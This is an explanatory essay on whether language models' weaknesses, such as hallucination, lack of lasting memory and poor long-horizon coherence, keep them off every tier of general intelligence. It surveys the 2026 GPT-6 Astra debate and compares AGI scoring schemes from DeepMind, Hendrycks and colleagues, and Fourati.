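# Do their weaknesses disqualify language models from general intelligence?

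## Tiers of general intelligence and the claim that language models belong on none

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are as broad as a human's, unlike a program that only plays chess. Researchers do not agree on a more exact definition. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* traces the term to a small group who kept the idea of thinking machines alive during the lean 1990s, when, one of them recalls, people thought you were a crank if you mentioned it. Companies have since adopted the term, and its meaning has shifted. Machines met some older definitions of AGI several years ago but still lack faculties that other definitions treat as essential.

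The current candidates for general intelligence are language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Their best results are very strong, but some researchers hold that particular weaknesses disqualify a language model from every tier of general intelligence, not just the higher ones.

### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict text. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that might come next. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the word that did come next. After repeating this over an enormous amount of text, developers train the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Most current models take images as well as text.

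The adjustable numbers are the model's weights, which normally stay fixed after training, no matter how many conversations the model has. The model can use only the parts of a conversation that are in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. This text can include the user's instructions, the exchange so far, documents, and tool output.

Developers run a model in a loop so that it can do work and not just talk. The model writes a command, such as one to search the web or run a program. Ordinary software executes the command and adds the result to the context window, and the model writes the next command. A model running in such a loop is called an agent. The software around it, called the harness, determines what the model sees, what it keeps from earlier steps and which tools it has. When the record of past steps grows too long for the window, the harness may replace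 it with a summary. Engineers call this compaction.

A language model's score can depend heavily on its harness, the software that runs it. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that compares AI systems with people on unfamiliar puzzle games, tested OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% with a harness that carried forward the model's own written notes, and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's internal reasoning state between requests and compacted long histories. Anyone ranking Astra therefore has to decide whether to rank the weights alone or the weights together with the harness. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would judge the whole system. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called it a detail whether memory sits in the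 weights or in a scratchpad, so long as the system learns from its user and adapts.

### What it means to place a system on a tier

A tier is a named level in a scheme that ranks AI systems by how broad and how strong their abilities are. OpenAI has a ladder of five levels. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in January 2025 that each of the five had people who would call it AGI, and that he hoped the levels would give a more specific idea of progress than a yes or no (PYMNTS, *Sam Altman*). Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI scheme rates breadth separately from performance.

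Breadth and skill can vary independently. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, while Musser considers the first large language models general but barely articulate. A system on a low tier is therefore general but not very skilled, while a system on no tier is not general, even if it is the best in the world at what it does, as chess programs are.

Language models are hard to place in a tier because their abilities are uneven, or "jagged." Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), said in October 2026 that some models were already superhuman in specific fields but struggled with tasks that people find fairly easy. A deficit is an ability on which a system falls clearly below the human level chosen for comparison. A narrow shortfall is a deficit that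 only lowers the system's score, while a disqualifier keeps the system out of the tier whatever its other scores. Test scores alone cannot determine which kind a deficit is. Showing that a deficit is a disqualifier takes a definition of the tier and an argument that the definition requires the missing ability.

### The exchange over GPT-6 Astra

Most of the people who argued about Astra in September 2026 supplied neither. In a podcast interview that Sources released on 1 September, two days before the launch, Altman called AGI poorly defined and an "irrelevant marketing term". According to the Australian outlet Information Age, he also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or close at least, and that declaring it would have no significance. He was warmer at a preview for important customers. According to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), he said there that he expected Astra to be the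 first model to invent new things in a way that matters, and called this "a very AGI-like thing".

Brockman went further when he briefed reporters on Astra for its launch on 3 September. He left them to decide whether the model qualified, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Axios quotes his parting words in the title of *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He was more tentative in a conversation with Stratechery recorded before the announcement. He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everybody would recognise as AGI, but it had not turned out like that. The model that crosses most people's threshold, he said, might be the one before Astra, Astra itself, or the next one.

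On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. He has an obvious stake in the claim, since Nvidia makes the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, 100,000 of them according to his post (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). It was his second such declaration of the year. In March he had agreed that AGI was here by a test the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed, which was whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Fortune (2026) called this a very unusual metric. Between the two declarations, according to TechSpot, he told investors that the milestone was senseless.

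Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims made for language models, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes the reply and agrees with him about Huang, but criticises Marcus too. He had helped to draft a definition of AGI, yet he was judging Astra by ten tasks from a bet, several of which, in Forrester's view, require superintelligence, meaning ability well beyond the human. Marcus had drawn up the tasks with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and the two agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists.

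Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, doubted that Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Matching every human ability is a strict standard for AGI, because one such failure disqualifies a system, and every system will probably have at least one for a long time.

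Others withheld judgement rather than ruling against Astra. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because nobody has a definition stable enough to judge by. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Johnson objects that labour markets and institutions determine which work has economic value. OpenAI has also used the phrase "generally smarter than humans", and she asks which humans, smarter at what, and with what tools and memory. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Greg Kamradt, president of ARC Prize, recalling that the foundation had said from the start that a perfect score on its test would not prove AGI. His colleague Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI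 number came from a harness, not the model*.

In November discussion turned to superintelligence. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. By 27 November Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had finished independent technical checks, and Inc. Russia reports that the main ones succeeded. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, had not yet recognised it as solved. On 22 November Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out that he named no model. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that this was a strange kind of superintelligence, since it could not yet drive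 a car unaided in all conditions.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65% in response to the same run of results, so he does not think it has arrived yet. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) declared that a threshold had been crossed, but acknowledged that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

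### Not yet high, on no tier, never

People who say that language models "are not AGI" may mean that the models have not reached a high tier, that they have not reached any tier, or that systems of this kind can never reach one.

LeCun was replying to Musk's claim of superintelligence, and a list of missing skills is enough to reject that claim. Someone can reject it and still think language models are general. Forrester's title, for example, describes AGI as having arrived but being barely competent. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that AGI came with the first large language models. As Musser reports it, his reason is that predicting the next word well takes both grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters this task can attempt an open-ended range of others. Musser notes that human abilities are more separate, since brain damage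 can take away someone's language and leave their mathematics and chess intact. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, makes the fullest case that language models belong on no tier. It is a reply to Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, who had argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, so success on a fixed set of tests cannot establish it. Benchmarks, the field's standard tests, isolate narrow abilities, and developers can train models towards them. Human-looking answers do not establish general intelligence either, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. They cite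 a 1964 experiment in which psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The birds went on to sort pictures they had never seen, but this does not show that pigeons reason abstractly.

The essay then lists what language models lack. They have no persistent goals, they struggle with long-horizon reasoning, and they are unreliable under uncertainty and on new problems. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call these limits "central rather than peripheral", and their case for placing language models on no tier depends on that claim. On their account, these weaknesses disqualify language models because they affect the abilities named in the original definition, whereas a peripheral weakness would be a narrow shortfall. The argument is valid if one accepts both the definition and the list. But the essay predates Astra, so the list may be out of date.

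It also drifts towards claiming that language models can never be generally intelligent. Its subtitle holds that statistical approximation is not general intelligence, and if that is right, a language model with a perfect memory and no false statements would only be a better approximation. A reader can accept its list of failings and still reject the subtitle, since engineers might fix every failing on the list. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, whom Musser also interviewed, objects to how these systems acquire their abilities. He argues that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet first. Brockman, by contrast, told the reporter behind Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* in the spring of 2026 that the debate about how far text models can go was over, and that they would go all the way to AGI.

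If language models will never reach any tier of general intelligence, they are on no tier now, and therefore not on a high one. The reverse does not follow. A model that fails to reach a high tier may still be on a low one, and a failure that keeps today's models off every tier may be fixed in the next release.

### Five candidate disqualifiers

Critics who place language models on no tier of general intelligence repeatedly cite five deficits. The most familiar is hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact, in the same fluent prose it uses for true ones. Quattrociocchi and colleagues count reliability under uncertainty among the requirements for general intelligence.

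They also object that language models lose coherence over long tasks. An agent may start sensibly but, many steps later, build on its own mistakes or lose track of its goal.

The third weakness is memory. Because its weights stay fixed, a model keeps nothing from earlier sessions unless the harness stores it and puts it back into the context window. Stratechery's interviewer suggested to Brockman that continuous learning might be what separates AGI from present systems. Brockman replied that written notes had already gone much further than anyone expected.

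Another suspicion is that models do well on problems that resemble their training text and badly on unfamiliar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to test how agents handle unfamiliar problems. An agent enters a game it has never seen and must explore it and infer the goal.

The last is physical competence, which is LeCun's argument. In a post that NDTV printed, he wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training. Whether this bears on AGI depends on the definition. Walsh's refers to cognitive capabilities, which may leave out most of what a body does, whereas OpenAI's "economically valuable work" includes many jobs that people do with their hands.

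## How tier schemes score an uneven set of abilities

Whether any of these five weaknesses keeps a language model off a tier depends on how the scheme combines many abilities into one rating. A model that is excellent at nine things and very poor at a tenth passes if the scheme requires a certain standard on most tasks, loses some points if the scheme takes an average, and fails if the scheme sets a minimum for every ability. Researchers have proposed schemes of each kind.

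### A standard on most tasks

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, laid out Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI as a grid. The rows are levels of performance compared with people. The two columns are levels of generality, the range of tasks on which a system reaches that performance. "Narrow" covers a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and "general" covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

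The lowest AI level, Emerging, requires a system to equal an unskilled human or do somewhat better. The next, Competent, requires it to match at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults. The higher levels are Expert (90th percentile), Exceptional (99th) and Superhuman (better than everyone). From Competent upwards, systems are compared only with people who have the skill, which makes the step from Emerging to Competent larger than it looks. For example, a model's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults.

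Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 they judged that ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but still Emerging at most things, including mathematics and tasks that depend on getting facts right. They therefore rated all three "Emerging AGI". Hallucination lowered the chatbots' level but did not keep them out of the general tiers, because the lowest of these includes systems that often get facts wrong.

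The placement dates from 2023, so it is weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra. The paper's September 2025 revision keeps it, but the passage still carries its 2023 date and the grid still lists 2023 chatbots. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, cites it as the answer to where we stand today. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a more recent judgement. It uses "AGI" to mean median human performance on most cognitive tasks, which it equates with the Competent level, and describes current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough".

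Morris and colleagues don't specify how many tasks count as "most". They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, because individual people are also inconsistent across tasks and are still generally intelligent. Yet they also write that, to show a system is not an AGI at some level, it is enough to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Read literally, this is as strict as Walsh's standard, under which one such failure disqualifies a system.

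The two statements are consistent if the tolerated failures are on unusual tasks. Morris and colleagues say that a system that passes most of a good benchmark might still fail some test nobody has tried, but that such failures would eventually be too atypical to matter. On this reading, a model could keep its rating if it failed at an obscure craft, but not if it failed at something nearly everyone does, such as remembering what happened yesterday. However, they leave open whether any tasks, such as metacognitive ones, must always be required, even though they call the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality.

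Until somebody writes that list, the effect of a deficit under this rule depends on how many tasks need the missing ability. Suppose a model must pass 90 tasks out of 100 and keeps nothing between sessions. It can still reach 90 if 8 of the tasks need lasting memory, but not if 12 do. A near miss on a task also counts the same as a complete blank.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise Morris and colleagues for treating systems as either narrow or general, with nothing in between. Their own scale, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has five grades of breadth, the fourth of which requires an agent to operate successfully across the majority of human cognitive task domains. On this scale a missing ability can lower a system by one grade, whereas under the two-way division any gap serious enough to affect generality moves the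 system from general to narrow.

### An average of ten abilities

Gary Marcus, who complained that Nvidia's chief executive had offered no definition of AGI, had already co-written one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. To measure this, the paper uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. It divides general intelligence into ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. Testers then give the system tasks like those psychologists give people. The scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, are as follows.

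| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The zero for storage means that neither model could retain new information for a later session. Under an average, a weakness can't lower the total by more than its weight, and some of the weaknesses that critics think decisive have small weights. Avoiding hallucinations, which is part of the retrieval score, is worth 4 points, and adaptation, which here means working out an unstated rule from feedback, is worth 1. GPT-5 scored zero on both, which lowered its total by 5 points out of 100. Physical skill has no weight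 because Hendrycks and colleagues set out to measure only mental abilities. They weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, which is a reasonable aim, but the equal weights aren't evidence that speed and memory storage matter equally.

A model with full marks on nine abilities and zero on memory storage would score 90% overall, but it could not remember what its user told it the day before.

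The definition is stricter than the totals make it look, though, because only a score of 100% counts as AGI. Each of the ten abilities can earn at most 10 points, however superhuman the model is at it, so a single deficit disqualifies a model. For deciding whether a model is AGI, averaging the ten scores is therefore equivalent to taking the lowest one. Strengths make up for weaknesses only when people treat a partial total as a measure of progress, or decide that 90% is near enough.

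In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is the score of a model that OpenAI has since replaced, so it does not measure the current state of the art.

### A minimum for every ability

Fares Fourati, of the Saudi university KAUST, thinks averaging is the wrong way to measure generality. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, calls the problem compensability: in an ordinary average, brilliance at one thing makes up for helplessness at another. He replaces it with a family of averages, the generalized mean, in which one number, p, determines how far strengths can compensate. For n abilities with scores s_1 to s_n, the formula is:

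M_p = ((s_1^p + s_2^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

A power mean raises every score to the power p, averages the results, then raises that average to the power 1/p. With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0 the formula would divide by zero, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p approaches minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. Two abilities at 90 and 10 have an arithmetic mean of 50, a geometric mean of 30, a harmonic mean of 18 and a minimum of 10.

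GPT-5's ten scores, each out of 10, are 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3. They add up to 57, so their arithmetic mean is 57%. Their geometric mean is 0%, because the 0, for memory storage, makes their product 0. If the model scored 1 on memory storage and its other scores stayed the same, the arithmetic mean would rise only to 58%. The product would be 7,257,600, whose tenth root is about 4.85, so the geometric mean would rise to about 49%.

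| Rule | GPT-5 as scored | With 1 for memory storage instead of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities scoring at least 4 out of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 57% | 58% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 49% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 37% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 10% |

The top row is a rough stand-in for the "most tasks" rule, and the extra point doesn't affect it. (The mark of 4 is arbitrary. With a mark of 5, only half the abilities pass.)

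The jump of 49 points comes from the geometric mean, not from a large change in the model. A system that gains one mark on one ability in ten can do only slightly more than before. But the geometric mean is zero whenever any score is zero, however high the others are. Once no score is zero, small gains have small effects, so a second point for storage would add only about 3 points, taking the result to 52%. GPT-5's geometric mean of zero therefore shows only that at least one of its scores is zero.

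This also makes the result depend heavily on the tester's judgment. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks for people to check by hand and report scores in whole points, which is too coarse for a rule under which the difference between 0 and 1 almost entirely determines the overall score. The choice between 0 and 1 could depend on a disputable question, such as whether notes saved by a harness count as memory.

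Fourati accepts that the strictest averages are "excessively punitive", and his proposed score softens them by averaging M_p over every value of p from −1 to 1. He starts from a slightly different total of 58% for GPT-5 and reports scores of 58%, 50%, 16%, 0% and 0% at p = 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. The average over the whole range is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

The 16% in that list is the geometric mean, which would be 0 if Fourati didn't replace every zero with a millionth of full marks. He describes this floor as a minimal detectable competence, but the same scores give 31% with a floor of a thousandth and 8% with a billionth, and no fact about GPT-5 makes one of these floors correct. The 24% also depends heavily on the one zero, which is for memory storage. In a thought experiment labelled "GPT-6?", Fourati raises that score to 30% and leaves the rest alone. This adds 3 points to the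 arithmetic mean, but by his formula it raises the 24% to roughly 55%.

He regards 24% as an upper bound, because each of the ten scores is an average of narrower ones. When he recalculates those averages with a geometric mean, GPT-5's auditory score falls from 60% to nearly zero, since the model scored zero on rhythm, on musical judgement and on hearing the separate sounds in words. Its scores for visual processing and speed fall in the same way. But a tone-deaf person's auditory score would also fall to nearly zero. Anyone who lets a single zero pull down a whole score has to decide how finely to divide abilities, because with fine enough divisions everyone would score zero on something.

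The choice of abilities matters just as much. Fourati also applies his method to 17 published benchmarks, where Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 67%, not far below its plain average of 72%. None of those benchmarks measures whether a model remembers anything from an earlier session. Fourati warns that a total covers only the abilities on the list.

Fourati argues for a strict rule because abilities depend on one another. In people, limits on working memory constrain reasoning, and in engineered systems the weakest component often limits the whole. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this bottleneck effect too. But GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and 7 out of 10 for reasoning while scoring zero for memory storage, so the missing ability didn't cap those two. Fourati could answer that short test questions don't need lasting memory, and that the bottleneck will show in work that needs several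 abilities together. He does say that a low score is a sign of fragility on such tasks, but that claim needs evidence from those tasks. Instead, he notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an abstract puzzle benchmark. This is weak support, because two percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

### Profiles without a total

Google DeepMind's newest scheme scores each ability separately and sets no rule for combining the scores. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list ten cognitive faculties, including learning, memory, metacognition and social cognition. They propose giving the same unpublished tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The resulting profile shows what percentage of those adults the system beats on each faculty. The paper's example profiles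 are of hypothetical systems. Good tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are still scarce, so Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced the framework together with a public contest to build more.

Even so, the framework leans towards judging a system by its weakest faculty. Burnell and colleagues write that a system lagging behind humans in one or more faculties clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence. That would exclude it from any tier defined as matching people in every faculty, but not from Emerging AGI, which has a much lower threshold.

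Some of their DeepMind colleagues go further. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Dan Altman and colleagues, 2026) bases a system's level of AGI on the floor of its general capability, whereas the 2023 scheme went by most tasks. The paper measures unevenness separately, with a "jaggedness index". It calculates how many standard deviations the model is above or below the human average on each task, caps extreme values, and takes the standard deviation of the results. A model equally bad at everything scores 0, so the index doesn't measure level. In the paper's two-task illustration, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in competition mathematics and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro improved on both, but much more on the puzzles, and its index fell to 0.91. The floor rose from well below the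 human average to somewhat above it.

A minimum rule also needs a specified level. One of Burnell and colleagues' sample profiles is a system above the human median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, about one person in a thousand would score that high. The real share must be larger, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, but it is still a minority. If the minimum were set at the median, most people would not count as generally intelligent, so a usable minimum has to be low enough for ordinary people to meet. How low depends on how a weakness in a given faculty affects a system's work, which Burnell and colleagues say researchers have yet to establish.

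## Tests for whether a deficit disqualifies

However a scheme combines its scores, a critic who holds that one weakness keeps a system off a tier is relying on an argument with four steps:

1. A system on this tier must have a certain ability.
2. This system lacks that ability.
3. Nothing that counts as part of the system makes up for the lack.
4. So this system is not on the tier.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching a well-educated adult, and such adults remember today what they learned yesterday. GPT-5, which scored zero for memory storage, does not. If notes saved by a harness don't count as its memory, GPT-5 is not AGI by their definition, however well it did in mathematics.

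The conclusion follows from the first three steps, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Step 1 is false if the tier doesn't require the ability, or requires much less of it than the critic assumes. Step 3 is false if a notebook or a search engine counts as part of the system. The word for the ability can also change meaning between steps 1 and 2, as when a critic says that general intelligence requires learning and that a language model can't learn because its weights are fixed. In the first claim "learning" means becoming able to do something new, and in the second it means changing the weights. A model that works out the rules of a new game from the text in its context window learns in the first sense but not the second.

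### From a failed test to a missing ability

A failed test is not enough to establish step 2, because people and animals often fail tests of abilities they have. Cognitive scientists separate competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what a creature does on a particular occasion. Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) applies this distinction to AI.

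One of his examples is babies, who drop their toys as if they had no idea that unsupported objects fall. But when psychologists showed them puppet shows, they stared longer at objects floating in the air than at objects on a surface, as if surprised. This suggests they knew about gravity all along but had poor control of their hands. The same method can also provide evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers had human parents raise a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it much more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

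*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes several ways a language model can fail a test of something it can do. For example, the test may also require an irrelevant skill. Hu and Frank asked models which was better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences, without asking the question. The probabilities were often better evidence of the models' grammatical knowledge than the answers.

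The comparison with people may also be unfair. In one study people beat models at matching subjects to verbs in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as people.

A model may instead fail because it does too little computation. One experimental model refines its internal state over several rounds before it answers. Researchers gave it a sentence about mini lamps made from glow sticks in jars, whose owner "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few rounds the model favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

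Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. A defender of language models could excuse any failure by saying the conditions weren't ideal, so the defence should count only if the failure goes away when someone changes the conditions. It is also irrelevant to definitions of general intelligence that concern performance. OpenAI's charter, for example, refers to systems that outperform people at work, and an ability that a system never shows at work doesn't help it meet that definition.

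### Does the stated definition require the ability?

This is the quickest of the seven tests of a deficit argument, and it bears directly on step 1. It works best when the definition is explicit. For example, the charter's definition, which Goldstuck quotes in full in *AI is now superior to humans*, begins with "highly autonomous". That phrase requires coherence over long tasks, because a model that needs a person to correct it every hour isn't highly autonomous, however good its work is in between. The charter doesn't mention memory, so a lack of memory would count only if it kept the system from doing most of the work.

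The test can also count against the critic. Quattrociocchi and colleagues appeal to a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, on which intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. Legg and Hutter turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. The sum runs over all computable environments. An agent with no lasting memory does badly in environments that require memory and keeps its reward in the others. Its total falls, but this doesn't disqualify it, because the formula sets no minimum for any ability. Quattrociocchi and colleagues need a threshold as well as the definition, and they don't give one.

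The main objection to the test is that it moves the dispute to the choice of definition, and people choose differently or decline to choose. Goldstuck reports that Greg Brockman of OpenAI called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when reporters pressed him, and no required ability follows from that. *Turing cycles*, a philosophy blog post, doubts that there is one thing to define. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so AI may have it in one sense but not in another. That seems right, but the test is still useful because a critic can say which sense is at issue.

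### Would the same lack disqualify a person?

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks rely heavily on this question in their *Nature* comment of February 2026. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, where all four work, summarises the argument on the University of California's website. They first argue that general intelligence need not be perfect, since few people have perfect knowledge even of their own specialism, or cover everything, since no individual can do every cognitive task. It also need not work as a human brain does or exceed human ability.

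Chen and colleagues then weigh the evidence in three tiers of increasing difficulty, much as people judge one another. The first tier is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The second, expert tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. They judge that the best large language models (LLMs) have reached the first two tiers, and conclude that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

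The test works well for ruling out requirements that people would fail. Chen and colleagues answer the objection that models hallucinate by pointing to human false memories, and the objection that they lack bodies by pointing to Stephen Hawking. They also complain that industry leaders demand perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody demands of an individual before calling them intelligent. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation", which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* explains as scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies a related term, the primatologist Frans de Waal's "anthropodenial", to people who dismiss a machine's capacity because the machine doesn't exercise it in a recognisably human way.

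Anyone who tests a model by comparing it with a person has to say which person. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of how well people solve the abstract puzzles that preceded ARC-AGI-3, warns that its averages show what a paid worker on an online job site typically does at a given rate of pay. Higher pay for correct answers or a broader sample might have produced different averages, and choices like these can determine whether a model has a deficit at all.

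A bigger problem is that the test excuses deficits one at a time. A person with a poor memory, a person who can't move, and a person who makes things up can each be generally intelligent. It doesn't follow that a system with all three deficits is generally intelligent, and no human example shows that it would be. Chen and colleagues need the comparison with humans to hold for all of a language model's deficits together.

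The blog post *Performance and Competence* discusses the roboticist Rodney Brooks's long-standing point that when a person does something intellectually sophisticated, we can reasonably assume they can do many other such things, but we can't assume the same of a machine. So if we excuse a person's weakness because of their other abilities, we can excuse the same weakness in a model only if someone has checked that the model has those abilities.

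In *AI and the human mind*, a reply also published in *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two black boxes to be judged by their outputs, when only the human mind is one. People designed and built language models, and we know that they work by statistically optimising next-word prediction. He argues that this principle is enough to explain their behaviour without any appeal to understanding, so establishing AGI would require showing that the known mechanism alone cannot fully account for what the system does.

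Vannacci is right that the two cases differ, but his criterion is too strong. Every physical system does what its mechanism makes it do, so if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, people would fail the criterion as well. We also can't infer much about the method a model learned from its training objective. A network trained to predict the answers to sums might memorize the answers or learn to add. Vannacci's objection also isn't about deficits, since it would apply equally to a model that had none. Neither is the philosopher Edward Feser's reply. *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* quotes him as saying that the whole argument is "a stale appeal to the Turing test", which by its nature can't distinguish intelligence from clever simulation.

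The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the opposite extreme. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their 2025 book *Going Whole Hog*, in which they call ChatGPT "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" that can know, believe and want things. On their view, observers make sense of a chatbot by attributing a whole set of attitudes and capabilities to it. A single failure does little to refute this, just as one wrong answer doesn't show that a person has no beliefs. But their view supports the claim that a chatbot thinks, not that its abilities are broad. A six-year-old is a full cognitive agent but would score poorly on the adult tests that Hendrycks and colleagues use.

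### Do other abilities fail because of it?

A weakness is more likely to be a narrow shortfall if it doesn't impair other abilities. On their project page, Hendrycks and colleagues call long-term memory storage a critical deficit in "foundational cognitive machinery", which implies that other abilities depend on it. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) makes a similar claim about metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Competent adults compensate for their weaknesses, as when a student who procrastinates gets a D on a midterm and then works twice as hard. This requires noticing that things are going badly, and in one of the paper's examples, a chess endgame, the model seems unable to do so. If that diagnosis is right, poor metacognition does more damage than its own score reflects, because it also stops a model from compensating for its other weaknesses.

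The paper also argues that the type of failure matters as well as the number. Because AI systems lack some of the abilities that produce human performance, people who see a model succeed at one task are bad at predicting how it will do on the next. An employer can plan around an employee who is always bad at arithmetic much more easily than one who is usually excellent at it but sometimes hopeless for no visible reason.

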